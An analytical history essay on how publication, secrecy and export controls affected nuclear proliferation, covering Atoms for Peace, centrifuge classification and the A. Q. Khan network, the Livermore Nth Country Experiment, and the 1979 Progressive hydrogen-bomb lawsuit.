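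Kroenig (2009), in *Importing the Bomb*, studied a narrower kind of help: transfers of enrichment technology, reprocessing technology or bomb designs. He found that these sensitive transfers were important in determining which countries got weapons. Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow (2014), in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, found a link between weapons programs and IAEA technical aid for making or processing nuclear fuel.

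Jo and Gartzke (2007), in *Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, examined countries' domestic capacity to build nuclear weapons. They treated having a weapons program and possessing weapons as separate stages, and scored each country on the resources a program would need, such as uranium deposits, chemical engineers, nuclear scientists and electricity. Countries with more of this capacity were more likely to develop nuclear weapons.

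Miller doubts that civilian nuclear power adds much to the risk. He compared countries with and without nuclear energy programs, using about 6,200 country-years (one country observed for one year) from 1954 to 2000. He then asked how often countries that had started weapons programs succeeded, and how the United States treated them.

| Miller's comparison | With an energy program | Without |
|---|---|---|
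| Starts a weapons program in a given year (power reactor operating) | 0.17% | 0.25% |
| Starts a weapons program in a given year (reactor operating or under construction) | 0.51% | 0.20% |
| Acquired weapons, among countries that tried | 4 of 9 | 3 of 8 |
| American intelligence assessments that underestimated the weapons program | 14.8% | 51.5% |
| American intelligence assessments that overestimated it | 48.1% | 15.2% |
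| Faced American sanctions in a given year of its weapons program | 29% | 8.9% |

The second row shows more than double the rate of weapons programs among countries with nuclear power, but rich industrial countries are both more likely to build reactors and more able to build bombs. After Miller controlled for wealth and industry, having a nuclear energy program multiplied the odds of starting a weapons program by 1.4, which he could not distinguish from no effect. Basic industrial capacity multiplied the odds by about 7. Seven of his nine statistical models estimated fewer weapons programs among countries with nuclear power, but none of the nine estimates was statistically significant.

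These percentages represent very few weapons programs, four in 780 country-years (0.51%) and eleven in 5,418 (0.20%), so one doubtful case can change the results. Iran had suspended work on its power reactor when it began its weapons program, and when Miller left Iran out, the link in his simplest model went from borderline to clearly insignificant. The third row depends just as much on one case. Miller counted North Korea as having no energy program, although a consortium led by the United States briefly started building a power reactor there. Counting it the other way would have made the success rates 50% with an energy program and 28.5% without. Miller acknowledges that his tests have limited power, but he argues that a large effect of the kind many experts expected should still have shown up.

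Fuhrmann and Miller can both be right, because they counted different things. Miller deliberately left out research reactors and cooperation agreements because he was studying electricity programs. More than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements about nuclear power but never began building a power reactor. India's plutonium came from a research reactor, and research reactors and training made up much of what Atoms for Peace delivered in its first years. Miller's reassuring result therefore has little bearing on the Indian route to a bomb. He says he was not testing nuclear know-how in general, which he thought would be "close to tautological" because nobody can build a nuclear weapon without some.

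None of these studies can separate the effect of publication from the effects of hardware and training. Researchers can compare countries that received a reactor or an agreement with countries that didn't, but the reprocessing papers of 1957 became available everywhere at once, which left no countries without them for comparison. Comparing the years before and after publication wouldn't isolate its effect either, because the same years brought the first reactor exports, the IAEA and new nuclear powers, any of which might have changed the number of weapons programs.

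Countries also received several kinds of help together. A single cooperation agreement might cover a reactor, its fuel, technical reports and places at an American laboratory, and Fuhrmann's data record that the agreement existed. Jo and Gartzke's scale counts trained people, some of whom had learned from the reactor or the reports. Even a perfect measure of who read which papers would be confounded, because governments already interested in weapons had more reason to read them and to sign agreements.

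The statistics give some indirect evidence. Industrial capacity is a much stronger predictor than having a power reactor. This fits the Indian case, where the published method was useful because India already had engineers and irradiated fuel.

### What openness bought

Miller's explanation for his result is also the best defense of Atoms for Peace. He accepts that a nuclear energy program makes a bomb technically easier to build, but argues that it makes a secret bomb program politically harder. A country with power reactors regularly buys equipment and material from foreign companies, and intelligence agencies can track those purchases. Its reactors and research centers are visible and usually under safeguards. It also has more to lose if suppliers cut it off.

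The intelligence figures in the table partly support this argument. They come from 60 declassified American assessments of 15 countries' weapons programs. When a country also had nuclear power, American analysts were much less likely to underestimate its weapons program but far more likely to overestimate it. Their assessments were not significantly more accurate, so openness seems mainly to have made them more suspicious. That is still useful to a government that fears surprise more than false alarms. The sample may also be biased, because officials chose which assessments to declassify and may have withheld those with the worst errors.

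Countries that avoided civilian programs sometimes kept their weapons programs hidden for longer. Israel began secretly building a reactor and a reprocessing plant with French help in the late 1950s, and American intelligence took a few years to discover the weapons program. North Korea had been building its plutonium reactor for two years before the United States noticed in 1982.

The United States had published the methods for reprocessing, the step where safeguards were weakest. Inspectors can count fuel rods at a reactor, but in a reprocessing plant the material is dissolved in tanks and pipes, and a small measurement error can hide a meaningful amount of plutonium. Cochran cites an internal IAEA assessment from the late 1970s that the agency's inspections could not reliably detect diversion from plants that handle nuclear material in bulk, such as reprocessing plants. The agency's governors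 voted in 1978 not to publish it.

The early agreements also required less inspection than the later ones. India gave only a promise for CIRUS. In 1978, after the Indian test, Congress began requiring countries that wanted American nuclear exports to accept safeguards on all their nuclear facilities. The other main suppliers adopted the same rule in 1992.

### Whether inspection needed the releases

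When suppliers did restrain a weapons program, it was by controlling deliveries. Sweden set up its nuclear energy program partly to make plutonium for weapons. By the early 1960s its reactors depended on American heavy water, and using them for weapons would have violated the spirit of its agreement with Washington. The Swedes then found that reactors running on enriched uranium would be cheaper, but the uranium would come from the United States, with American inspections. Washington kept the uranium price low to encourage the switch.

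Taiwan's officials reached a similar conclusion in 1977. Most officials at a meeting on American demands thought Taiwan had to accept them, because it expected nuclear power to supply half its electricity and the United States controlled the fuel. Canada threatened to withhold reactors from South Korea unless it gave up a planned reprocessing plant. Miller, who describes all three cases, warns that they were easy ones, since the countries were allies or friends of the United States and had other reasons to give way. The cases are therefore better evidence of how the pressure worked than of how often it would work.

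Suppliers could stop delivering reactors, heavy water and fuel, but they could not take back a published method, which a country could use without signing an agreement. The United States' control over fuel supplies depended on secrecy. Countries bought its enriched uranium because few could make their own, and enrichment was the part of the fuel business whose methods it had mostly kept classified.

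Some release was still unavoidable. A company can't easily sell a reactor whose workings are secret, and the buyer's staff have to know how to run it safely. Secrecy had also failed to stop small reactors. In July 1951 Norway and the Netherlands started a joint research reactor, using Norwegian heavy water and uranium that the Dutch had ordered before the war and hidden from the Germans. The Norwegian designers had learned what they needed from the Smyth Report, French colleagues and conversations with Manhattan Project veterans. American, British and Canadian officials decided in 1950 to declassify low-power research reactors, partly because the French and Norwegian projects had made secrecy awkward. If the United States had kept refusing to help such countries, they would have built reactors anyway and owed it no inspections.

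This argument is much weaker for reprocessing. Miller points out that a small nuclear energy program has little economic reason to reprocess its fuel. A country could run power reactors for decades on imported uranium, under inspection, without separating any plutonium. American companies that wanted to reprocess could have worked from Confidential reports, as they did with thousands of reactor documents that the commission downgraded but didn't publish. The United States could also have offered to take back its customers' spent fuel. Customers might have resented being denied part of the technology, but they accepted the same restriction on enrichment.

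American secrecy would have had a limited effect because other countries could also share reprocessing methods. French chemists presented their own process for extracting plutonium at Geneva in 1955, more than a year before the main American release, and France later gave Israel direct help with a plant. The published methods also left much of the work of building a plant still to do. In the 1970s Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan all tried to import reprocessing or enrichment technology, and in every case the United States managed, at least in part, to block the exports or tighten the safeguards. Reprocessing methods had been public for well over a decade, yet governments still wanted to buy whole plants. Withholding the American papers would probably have delayed these countries only slightly. It would have mattered more to India, which had the fuel, the engineers and the intention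 to build a plant itself.

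## The gas centrifuge, a method classified after it had been published

The United States mostly kept its uranium enrichment methods secret during Atoms for Peace, and a country that wanted to copy them also needed an enormous factory. *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025) quotes R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), who says the wartime plant at Oak Ridge used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. By the 1960s, according to Kemp, a few engineers with several dozen technicians could build a plant that would fit in a school cafeteria, run off one diesel generator, and enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year.

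The gas centrifuge, a more efficient method, had made this possible. A centrifuge is a hollow cylinder that spins uranium gas so fast that the slightly heavier atoms drift outward, away from the lighter ones that a bomb needs. A better training method would similarly help someone evading AI chip controls by letting a small cluster do the work of a large one. In 1960 the United States and three allies agreed to make the centrifuge secret, although German and American laboratories had already published much of their work on it.

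### Why efficiency made plants harder to find

The older method, gaseous diffusion, needed hundreds or thousands of large compressors, which used a lot of power and gave off a lot of heat. A centrifuge plant uses about a sixtieth as much electricity per square meter, roughly as much as a food-service business, and can fit in an ordinary industrial building. It also leaks very little gas. *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) concludes that inspectors couldn't realistically find such a plant unless they already knew where to look.

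American officials understood this early. In February 1960 Union Carbide, the company that ran Oak Ridge for the Atomic Energy Commission, estimated that a small centrifuge plant would need four megawatts, compared with hundreds or even thousands for a gaseous diffusion plant. A year later an Oak Ridge chemist, A. E. Cameron, studied how inspectors might enforce a worldwide ban on producing bomb material. He rated their chances of finding a centrifuge plant "very poor" if its builders meant to hide it. *The Gas Centrifuge Secret* (Burr, 2015), published by the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, includes Cameron's report and other declassified papers.

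The centrifuge also weakened export controls. An order for hundreds of large compressors is hard to disguise, but a small centrifuge plant needs less equipment, and more countries can make the parts themselves as precision machine tools and strong materials spread. The Federation of American Scientists' *Centrifuges and Nuclear Weapon Proliferation* describes this spread as steady. Governments couldn't simply ban the centrifuge, because it is also the cheapest way to make reactor fuel. According to Wood and colleagues, a plant large enough to fuel one power reactor could make uranium for dozens of weapons a year, and its owner could start doing so within days.

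### Zippe's work in the Soviet Union and Virginia

The Manhattan Project tried centrifuges but gave up on them in 1944 because they kept breaking down. Gernot Zippe, an Austrian physicist, did the most to bring a reliable one to the West. He had worked on the problem with Max Steenbeck while a prisoner in the Soviet Union. Their improvements were clever, but they used engineering ideas that mostly dated from around 1900, according to a history of the centrifuge by Kemp. *Zippe's Centrifuges* (Wellerstein, 2012) summarizes that history. Kemp thinks the Americans could have built a working machine during the war if they had tried other designs.

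The Soviets let Zippe go in 1956. He briefed American officials in Washington early the next year, and in 1958 the Atomic Energy Commission recruited him to repeat his Soviet work at the University of Virginia, where the wartime centrifuge research had been based. He stayed until 1960 and wrote progress reports with diagrams and photographs.

Those reports were unclassified. Zippe later recalled that his German employer, Degussa, had a contract with the university to exchange information about his work without limit. His American managers knew the work was sensitive, since they classified papers of his that the contract didn't cover. But they briefed British visitors, and the main reports went out to a distribution list.

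Union Carbide then set up a team of no more than fifteen people to build on the Soviet design. Within fifteen months, the team had learned to make every component itself and was running a cascade, a set of linked centrifuges that enriches the gas step by step. The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012) includes Kemp's account of the project. The team had advantages that few foreign groups could match, including an employer with long experience of handling uranium gas. Still, earlier that year the company had reported that nobody was known to have run even two centrifuges together.

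### The American request of 1960

In 1954, before Zippe arrived, Brazil tried to buy three low-capacity centrifuges from a firm in occupied West Germany, but the occupation authorities blocked the sale at Washington's urging. Brazil got its machines a few years later, after the occupation ended. By 1960 an American official had dismissed them as "slightly obsolete".

By then the Atomic Energy Commission was worried about much better machines. Its research director told other agencies in February 1960 that about twenty countries could build a plant that would make enough uranium for ten weapons a year. The commission had decided to classify American work, but the West Germans, whose program it considered the most advanced in the world, were publishing theirs. Algie Wells, who ran the commission's international division, warned that American secrecy would be useless if German research stayed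 open.

Secrecy had opponents inside and outside the government. General Electric and Dow Chemical wanted to develop the centrifuge openly. Arthur Hartman, a State Department official, thought German companies might tell both governments "to go to hell", and suggested an internationally controlled plant instead. John McCone, the commission's chairman, thought secrecy was "worth trying", though he expected it and export controls to hold only for a while. He also proposed selling American reactor fuel so cheaply that nobody else would bother to enrich uranium. That might have discouraged companies, but not a government that wanted bombs.

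In July a team of American officials visited Bonn, The Hague and London. The Germans were more willing than the Americans had expected, although they feared that secret nuclear research would look like a weapons program, which their treaties prohibited. German law also prevented them from classifying the work if British or Dutch scientists were free to publish the same things, so each country needed the others to agree.

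Jacob Kistemaker, who led the Dutch program, told the visitors that the Germans had "widely published" their research on how gas flows inside a centrifuge, as well as data on cascades. He thought restricting the technology might depend on the practical know-how, which was still unpublished. The British had classified their own research but doubted that this would be enough. They said a country working from the open literature might still produce bomb material, though not economically, and the American team conceded the point.

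West Germany adopted secrecy in October 1960 and the Netherlands early in 1961. Officials later called the informal understanding among the four countries a "gentlemen's agreement". Charles Sullivan of the State Department told Congress that they aimed to classify "any further developments", including improved machines and the design of whole plants. The countries didn't try to recall what scientists had already published.

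The negotiations themselves drew attention to the centrifuge. A trade newsletter reported the American request in August, which infuriated the Germans, and on October 11 *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* ran front-page stories describing the centrifuge as a cheap route to the bomb. The stories didn't explain how to build one, but a government that had never considered centrifuges now knew that the United States feared them, much as Stalin had learned from Truman's hydrogen bomb announcement what the Americans thought worth trying.

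Zippe's reports stayed available. When a Swedish department asked the University of Virginia about them in 1965, the university replied that it had run out of spare copies and suggested asking the Atomic Energy Commission. Mahdi Obeidi, who ran Iraq's centrifuge program in the 1980s, said he got his copy from an Italian on the original distribution list. When Wellerstein wrote about the reports in 2012, they were on a Department of Energy website. Zippe himself, however, had to leave the American program because, as a foreigner, he couldn't work on classified research. He went back to Degussa.

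### A secret that three countries wanted to sell

A small group can keep a secret more easily than a large one. Through 1966, at most about 600 Americans had held clearances for centrifuge work, compared with 20,000 for gaseous diffusion and half a million for nuclear weapons. But Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands wanted to enrich uranium commercially, and in 1967 they began planning a joint business.

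*Hybrid knowledge* (Krige, 2012) studies the American and British engineers who worked together on centrifuges during the 1960s. Washington would accept the European venture as long as Britain gave its partners no American Restricted Data. Britain considered the design its own, developed from Zippe's unclassified work. According to *More on Centrifuge History* (Wellerstein, 2012), the United States threatened to end all nuclear exchanges with Britain unless it could check the design for itself. It eventually accepted the British design, but the dispute exposed a weakness in classifying a method late, because it's hard to prove which of two teams an idea belongs to after both have read the same open reports and compared notes for years.

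The three countries signed the Treaty of Almelo on March 4, 1970, and their companies founded Urenco the next year to sell uranium enrichment, according to NEI Magazine. A business with employees in three countries now held the classified centrifuge method.

Krige also found that British officials privately warned the Americans about centrifuges while governments were negotiating the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The Americans were less worried, partly because they trusted classification and export controls to contain the technology. The treaty has no special rule for centrifuges. Krige told Wellerstein that Washington was also afraid of reopening a text the Soviets had finally accepted and wanted to keep the West Germans' support, so confidence in secrecy may not have been the main reason. Britain hoped to profit from centrifuges and didn't press the matter.

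### Kemp's case that countries could do it themselves

Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argues that nearly every country could build the basic centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help or any material that exporters can control. He bases this on the histories of about twenty national programs and on once-secret American and British studies. He and his colleagues also interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, he says that technology was once a real barrier, but that the barrier disappeared during the 1970s and 1980s as ordinary industry caught up with a machine that had hardly changed.

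Accounts of his findings differ slightly. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that he examined 21 programs and found 14 countries that had acquired centrifuges with minimal technical and human resources. Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, says in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* that 13 of 20 countries managed without outside help. By either count, about two-thirds of the countries did most of the work themselves.

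Many of the teams were small. Australia's program started with two engineers and had no more than six researchers in its first three years, and people who knew the Brazilian program remember a staff of ten to twenty. Kemp estimates that countries took two years on average to develop their own simple design.

He concludes from this that governments rely too heavily on restricting technology and should work harder on the reasons countries want nuclear weapons, such as fear of their neighbors or a desire for status. He doesn't want to abolish the controls, because he thinks they still make it harder to build high-performance centrifuges and add to the difficulties of governments that are bad at running research programs, with Libya as his clearest example.

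Kemp's evidence shows that small teams could develop a centrifuge. It shows less about whether a poor country could secretly build a plant full of them, since many of the countries that succeeded alone had plenty of industry and no urgent wish for a bomb. Italy and Sweden, for instance, never built nuclear weapons. Kemp also counts countries that could read Zippe's reports and the German papers as having succeeded "without foreign help", so their success is partly due to the early openness.

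### What A. Q. Khan stole and sold

The countries that most alarmed the United States acquired centrifuges by a different route. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist working for Urenco in the Netherlands, copied centrifuge blueprints after India's 1974 nuclear test and took them home. He used them and his contacts among European suppliers to build the plant that enriched uranium for Pakistan's first bomb. He later sold old parts and drawings abroad. Iran received its first shipment in 1987, Libya also bought from him, and North Korea used one of his designs.

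*Gas Centrifuges and Nuclear Proliferation*, a presentation on the illicit trade, concludes that Iran, Pakistan and North Korea could not make centrifuges on their own and turned to foreign procurement. If that is right, the published reports were not enough for the countries that secrecy was supposed to stop, and those countries had to wait for someone to steal the rest of what they needed.

Khan's suppliers could evade the export controls at fairly low cost. He told an Egyptian newspaper in 1999 that his program relied mainly on front companies abroad, which bought equipment for it and added 15% to 25% to the price, according to exportcontrols.info. That markup doesn't include losses from delays, failed deliveries or detection.

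Montgomery, in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, argues that Khan's help slowed his customers down. Khan had stolen incomplete plans for a complicated centrifuge that Urenco had already abandoned, and the plans didn't explain its designers' choices of materials and dimensions. Pakistan dropped work on a simpler centrifuge to pursue this one. Kemp estimates that the Pakistani design took six years, three times the average for countries that developed a simple one themselves. Iran and Libya received the same difficult design, along with used and broken parts.

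The comparison between six years and two is suggestive, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the stolen plans, because Pakistan had less industry than many of the countries in Kemp's average and might have needed more than two years for a simple machine too. Feroz Khan, a historian of the Pakistani program, believes the network gave Iran a head start. Kemp thinks Iran would have done better with the older, simpler type that Zippe had described in public.

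Buying from abroad also left evidence. Khan's customers used the same parts, so once intelligence agencies knew what to look for in one country, they could look for it in the others. American and British agents had penetrated the network by 2000, and in 2003 they intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, which then gave up its program. A country that built everything at home from published papers would have left them much less to find. But the evidence didn't always lead to prompt discovery. Iran kept its program largely secret for more than fifteen years while buying from Khan.

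### How much time secrecy gained

The best contemporary estimate of delay comes from Union Carbide's 1964 update of its 1960 study. Union Carbide estimated how long countries that knew about American centrifuge development, and countries that didn't, would each need to build a small, hidden plant that could produce enough uranium for a weapon.

| Kind of country | 1960 estimate | 1964, without American knowledge | 1964, with American knowledge |
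|---|---|---|---|
| Highly industrial, such as West Germany or Sweden | 5 years | 8 years | 5 years |
| Some industry, such as Brazil or Israel | 6.5 years | about 9 years | about 7 years |
| Little industry, such as Egypt | 8 years, with foreign help | could not do it | about 9 years, with advisers and imported equipment |

On these figures, secrecy would delay an industrial country by about three years and a country with some industry by about two. It could stop a country with little industry, but only if that country also got no foreign advisers or equipment. The 1964 study put Pakistan in this group. Pakistan later got its centrifuges with stolen plans, imported equipment and a metallurgist who had worked at Urenco, so the study's forecast of what it would need was fairly accurate.

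But these were predictions by a contractor, and Kemp's histories suggest that they underestimated outsiders. If a country could develop a basic centrifuge from open sources in about two years, secrecy can't have delayed that step by three. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because a country with a working centrifuge still has to build a plant. Secrecy might have delayed a country's first centrifuge only slightly, but in building a good one and connecting hundreds of them it might have caused a much longer delay. The commission's own experts wrote in 1967 that a country without access to the latest technology might still make "significant progress" using unclassified information.

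The 1960 agreement probably did more to keep later improvements off the market than to protect the basic method. Without it, General Electric, Dow and Degussa might have spent the 1960s publishing and selling better centrifuges, and a country that wanted a bomb could have bought a modern machine with instructions. Urenco's designs instead stayed secret until the mid-1970s, nearly fifteen years after the agreement. The secrecy delayed Pakistan for much less time than that, because Khan copied the blueprints soon after the Indian test gave his country a stronger reason to want a bomb.

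Secrecy did not hold back the Soviet Union, where the new centrifuge had been developed, or China, which had already received the technology from Moscow by 1960, when Congress was worrying about China getting it. Sweden, Italy and Australia could work from public information, and they stopped short of weapons for reasons unrelated to secrecy. Secrecy might have most slowed countries that had weak industry and badly wanted a bomb.

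The most striking example is Iran, which received Khan's first drawings in 1987 and began testing its first complete cascade in April 2006, nearly nineteen years later. Secrecy about newer designs may explain some of that delay, but so may bad parts, inexperienced engineers, export controls and a suspension of enrichment that Iran accepted during negotiations in 2003. As with the reprocessing papers, researchers have no unaffected countries for comparison, and nobody has reliably estimated how much of the delay was due to secrecy.

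## The Nth Country Experiment and the hydrogen bomb article: what outsiders could work out

In 1964, the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in Livermore, California, which designed nuclear weapons, asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design an atomic bomb using only published information. Union Carbide, another Atomic Energy Commission contractor, was working on a similar question that year, estimating how long other countries would need to build a centrifuge plant. American officials worried that an unknown number of countries would follow the first few in getting the bomb. They called this the "Nth country problem", and the laboratory named its project the Nth Country Experiment.

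Fifteen years after Livermore set out to learn how much a capable outsider could discover, the government sued a magazine to stop it from printing what a journalist had worked out about the hydrogen bomb. The lawsuit raised the question of whether the government could silence an outsider who had already made such a discovery.

### Three physicists at Livermore

David Dobson and David Pipkorn started in May 1964, each working half-time. Robert Selden joined them full-time in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the next year. All three had recently finished doctorates in physics, none in a field close to bomb design. Dobson had never taken a course in nuclear physics, and Selden knew nothing about explosives except that TNT was one. *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (Frank, 1967) puts the total effort at three man-years, spread over two and a half years. Almost half of that effort went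 into reports and other paperwork, according to *Postshot Activities of the Nth Country Experiment* (Dobson, Selden and Frank, 1969).

The physicists could read anything unclassified, and they could ask Livermore's staff for calculations and the results of simulated experiments. They had to ask in writing, because a raised eyebrow might have revealed that they were on the right track. The staff answered only what the physicists asked. James Frank, the weapons designer who coordinated the answers, compared his colleagues to a New Englander who tells a tourist that the road goes to Boston but doesn't mention that the tourist is heading the wrong way.

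The Atomic Energy Act made anything the three worked out about bomb design Restricted Data, so they needed security clearances to keep notebooks based on library books. Someone remarked that their later briefings should be labelled "Unclassified-Restricted Data".

The team chose the harder of the two designs the United States used in 1945, partly because they found it a more appealing problem. They thought they could have finished the simpler design much sooner. Two Livermore physicists who reviewed the work, F. S. Eby and L. S. Germain, pointed out that a real government might care more about quick results.

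In April 1967 the laboratory put the design through a hypothetical test. Frank told the physicists that a real test would have made "a pretty impressive bang", roughly on the scale of Hiroshima, according to an account the National Security Archive (2025) published with the declassified papers. A State Department announcement called the design workable. But Eby and Germain thought the team's confidence in its predicted yield was unwarranted, because the result was so sensitive to things the team knew little about.

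The Department of Energy has blacked out the laboratory's formal conclusions, but it was never secret that the experiment succeeded using only unclassified sources. The department also withheld the list of books and articles the physicists used. Anyone could read each item, but a weapons program could have learned from the list which ones were worth finding. Manley's reviewers had argued in the 1940s about whether collecting harmless facts in one place could be dangerous, and in this case the government decided that it could.

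### What the experiment left out

Frank named making the nuclear material and designing the weapon as the two technical problems for a country that wants a few bombs. The experiment dealt only with the design. Under its rules, the physicists assumed that they could have any material in any shape, so the experiment left out manufacturing too. Newspapers later reported that students had built an atomic bomb, and *Re-examining The Nth Country Experiment (1967)* (2012) objects that they had built nothing.

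A country with a bomb design would still need plutonium. Livermore estimated that a reactor and its processing plants would cost about $60 million to build and $10 million a year to run, with several hundred employees. Building them would take years, so, as in the Soviet project, keeping the design secret might not delay a first bomb by much. Burr (2003), in *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's Concerns*, also considers access to nuclear material the main barrier, but thinks officials were right to be very careful about releasing designs.

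The result also depended on who the three physicists were. Frank doubted that just any three could have done it, and he placed these in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. They had Livermore's computers and the help of its senior staff, which few small countries could match. But they worked part-time for much of the project and couldn't talk through their ideas with experienced colleagues, as a real team would have. Unlike the wartime scientists at Los Alamos, they knew that a bomb would work and could read twenty years of newer research on explosives and reactors.

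### Howard Morland's article

A hydrogen bomb uses an atomic bomb to set off nuclear fusion, and it can be far more powerful than an atomic bomb alone. The Livermore team wrote in 1966 that it saw no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb without testing, but that further study might change its mind.

In 1978 the editors of *The Progressive*, a left-leaning monthly in Madison, Wisconsin, asked a freelance writer named Howard Morland for an article on government secrecy. Morland was an Air Force veteran who had taken a few science courses in college. *Born Secret* (DeVolpi, Marsh and colleagues, 1981) describes his six months of research. He studied the Congressional Record, toured museums and weapons factories, and interviewed Department of Energy officials and outside physicists. In the interviews he could notice how officials reacted to his questions, the sort of hint that Livermore had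 tried to keep from its physicists.

George Rathjens, a political scientist at MIT, saw a draft and urged the editors not to print it. When they refused, he gave it to the government. The editors then sent the Department of Energy the final version and asked it to check the facts. The department replied that parts of the article were Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite them. The magazine declined, and on March 8, 1979, the government sued.

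Sam Day, the managing editor, believed that secrecy about the bomb did nothing to stop foreign governments from building one and mainly kept the American public out of decisions about the arms race. Morland thought citizens needed the information to form informed opinions about nuclear weapons.

### The arguments over an injunction

The government accepted that some of Morland's facts were already public. It argued that public facts can become secret when somebody combines them, and that the article also contained a core of unpublished information. The secretaries of state and defense told the court that publication would help hydrogen bombs spread. Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos, said in an affidavit that the public literature did not reveal the ideas in the manuscript. One of the magazine's experts, Theodore Postol, answered with an affidavit that drew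 on Bethe's own article about the hydrogen bomb.

Postol and the three other physicists who wrote *Born Secret* worked together at Argonne National Laboratory, and all four had reviewed Morland's draft before the lawsuit. They found serious errors in it and none of the measurements a builder would need. A couple of the ideas were new to them, but they thought any competent physicist who tried would reach them too. They also thought a country starting from the article would still need a multibillion-dollar program. One of the four, George Stanford, nevertheless warned the magazine that making the bomb seem less mysterious might encourage someone to start research they otherwise wouldn't have.

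According to an affidavit that the magazine printed in *The United States vs. The Progressive*, eleven lines of the manuscript contained the bomb's basic secret. If that is right, the two sides were mostly arguing about whether other countries' physicists could work out that secret themselves.

In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, Judge Warren (1979) accepted that "one does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement", but thought the article might help a medium-sized country move faster by steering it away from dead ends. He cited a French team in the late 1930s that made an elementary mistake about chain reactions, which no other nuclear physicist noticed for about a year. He found that the article "could materially reduce" the time certain countries would need to develop a hydrogen bomb, but did not estimate by how much.

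Warren also argued that if the secret was so easy to find, more than five countries should have had hydrogen bombs 26 years after the first American one. This argument is weaker than it sounds. A hydrogen bomb needs an atomic bomb to set it off, so secrecy about the design can't have been what stopped countries that had no atomic bomb. By March 1979 only six countries were known to have tested any nuclear device, and five of them had gone on to hydrogen bombs. The sixth, India, had tested only once.

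Another of his examples was the British physicist G. I. Taylor, who calculated the power of the first atomic explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine. Warren took this as proof that some people can work out much more than others from the same public source. But Taylor was hardly an outsider, since he had come to Los Alamos during the war and helped its physicists with problems they had been treating too mathematically (MacKenzie 1996, *Knowing Machines*).

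Warren decided the case by comparing two possible mistakes. Wrongly stopping the article would damage the freedom of the press, which a later court could put right, while wrongly allowing it might help bring about a nuclear war. Before ruling, he offered to appoint a panel of weapons scientists and journalists to find a compromise. The Federation of American Scientists, which had urged the magazine to consider the harm its article could do, had suggested the panel. The parties did not agree to it, and in late March he issued a preliminary injunction.

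### Why the government gave up

Everyone learned from the lawsuit that there was a secret an amateur could work out. Erwin Knoll, the magazine's editor, described one result in a recording archived by MPR (1979), the Minnesota public radio network. Joe Manning, a *Milwaukee Sentinel* reporter, spent a week in public libraries and then published his own article on hydrogen bombs. Knoll said the court order barred him from saying whether Manning had got it right, though the magazine had thought the article important enough to submit as evidence.

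MacKenzie writes that the government's effort also backfired by more or less confirming some of Morland's guesses. A researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found a detailed weapons report, which officials had declassified by mistake, on the open shelves of the library at Los Alamos.

On September 16, 1979, a Madison newspaper printed a letter from Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, giving his own account of the hydrogen bomb. The government dropped its case against *The Progressive* the next day. The magazine published Morland's article in November, according to MTSU's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.)*. The courts had blocked its publication for about half a year, which DeVolpi and colleagues called the longest such restraint in American history.

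No state is publicly known to have gained from the article. India and North Korea said they tested hydrogen bombs in 1998 and 2017, respectively, but there is no public evidence that either used Morland's work. This doesn't prove much, since a weapons program has no reason to disclose that it used a magazine article. By the time those countries were ready to build one, they could have read much fuller accounts. MacKenzie mentions an illustrated coffee-table book from the late 1980s that discussed hydrogen bomb design in detail.

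### Skills that are hard to write down

MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi's 1995 article, reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, is the best-known argument that public information is not enough to make a nuclear weapon. The two sociologists distinguish explicit knowledge from tacit knowledge. Explicit knowledge "can be formulated in words or symbols", according to the definition quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*, so a document can carry it anywhere. People get tacit knowledge through practice or from working with others, and it usually spreads only when people who have it move.

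MacKenzie and Spinardi's main example is Los Alamos. By early 1943 its physicists already understood the principle of an atomic bomb and much of the nuclear physics. In 1942 Oppenheimer had guessed that three experienced physicists, and perhaps three younger ones, could solve the theoretical problems. The laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000 less than three years after the first plans for it. Jobs that had looked routine, such as refining and shaping the metals or making precise explosives, had turned into research projects.

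The sociologists also interviewed American weapons designers, who said that even their best computer programs only approximated a real explosion. The designers were pleased if a test came within 25 percent of the prediction, and they relied on experience to judge which changes to a design were safe. Dennis writes in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* that the American laboratories needed about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a designer with this judgment. Even at the height of the Cold War, the country had only about fifty such designers.

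If such skill exists only in people, it can disappear. A piece in The Independent argued that if designers die without training successors, others can recover their knowledge only through a process much like the original invention. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that the world could to some extent uninvent nuclear weapons. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (2023) builds on this idea, treating the loss of tacit knowledge as one way to make disarmament harder to reverse.

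In the Nth Country Experiment, three people with no teacher produced a bomb design that experienced designers expected to explode. This is evidence that a first, crude design doesn't require years of apprenticeship. But the experiment tested only the work that people can do with books and calculations. The team was about the size that Oppenheimer had imagined for the theory, and the rules excluded most of the work that had occupied the other thousands of people at Los Alamos, so the result doesn't show whether three beginners could have built the bomb.

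Livermore's early history fits the sociologists' view better. When the laboratory opened in 1952, its designers had access to all of Los Alamos's written knowledge, yet their first two tests failed. One explosion was too weak to knock down the tower that held the device. Dennis blames the designers' lack of experience, though unfamiliar designs and materials also made the job harder. Pakistan reportedly received bomb blueprints from China in 1982, and Dennis thinks they hardly sped up its program, because its engineers still had to learn how to build a bomb. He expects a lack of tacit knowledge to cause early failures and raise costs, but not to stop a determined country.

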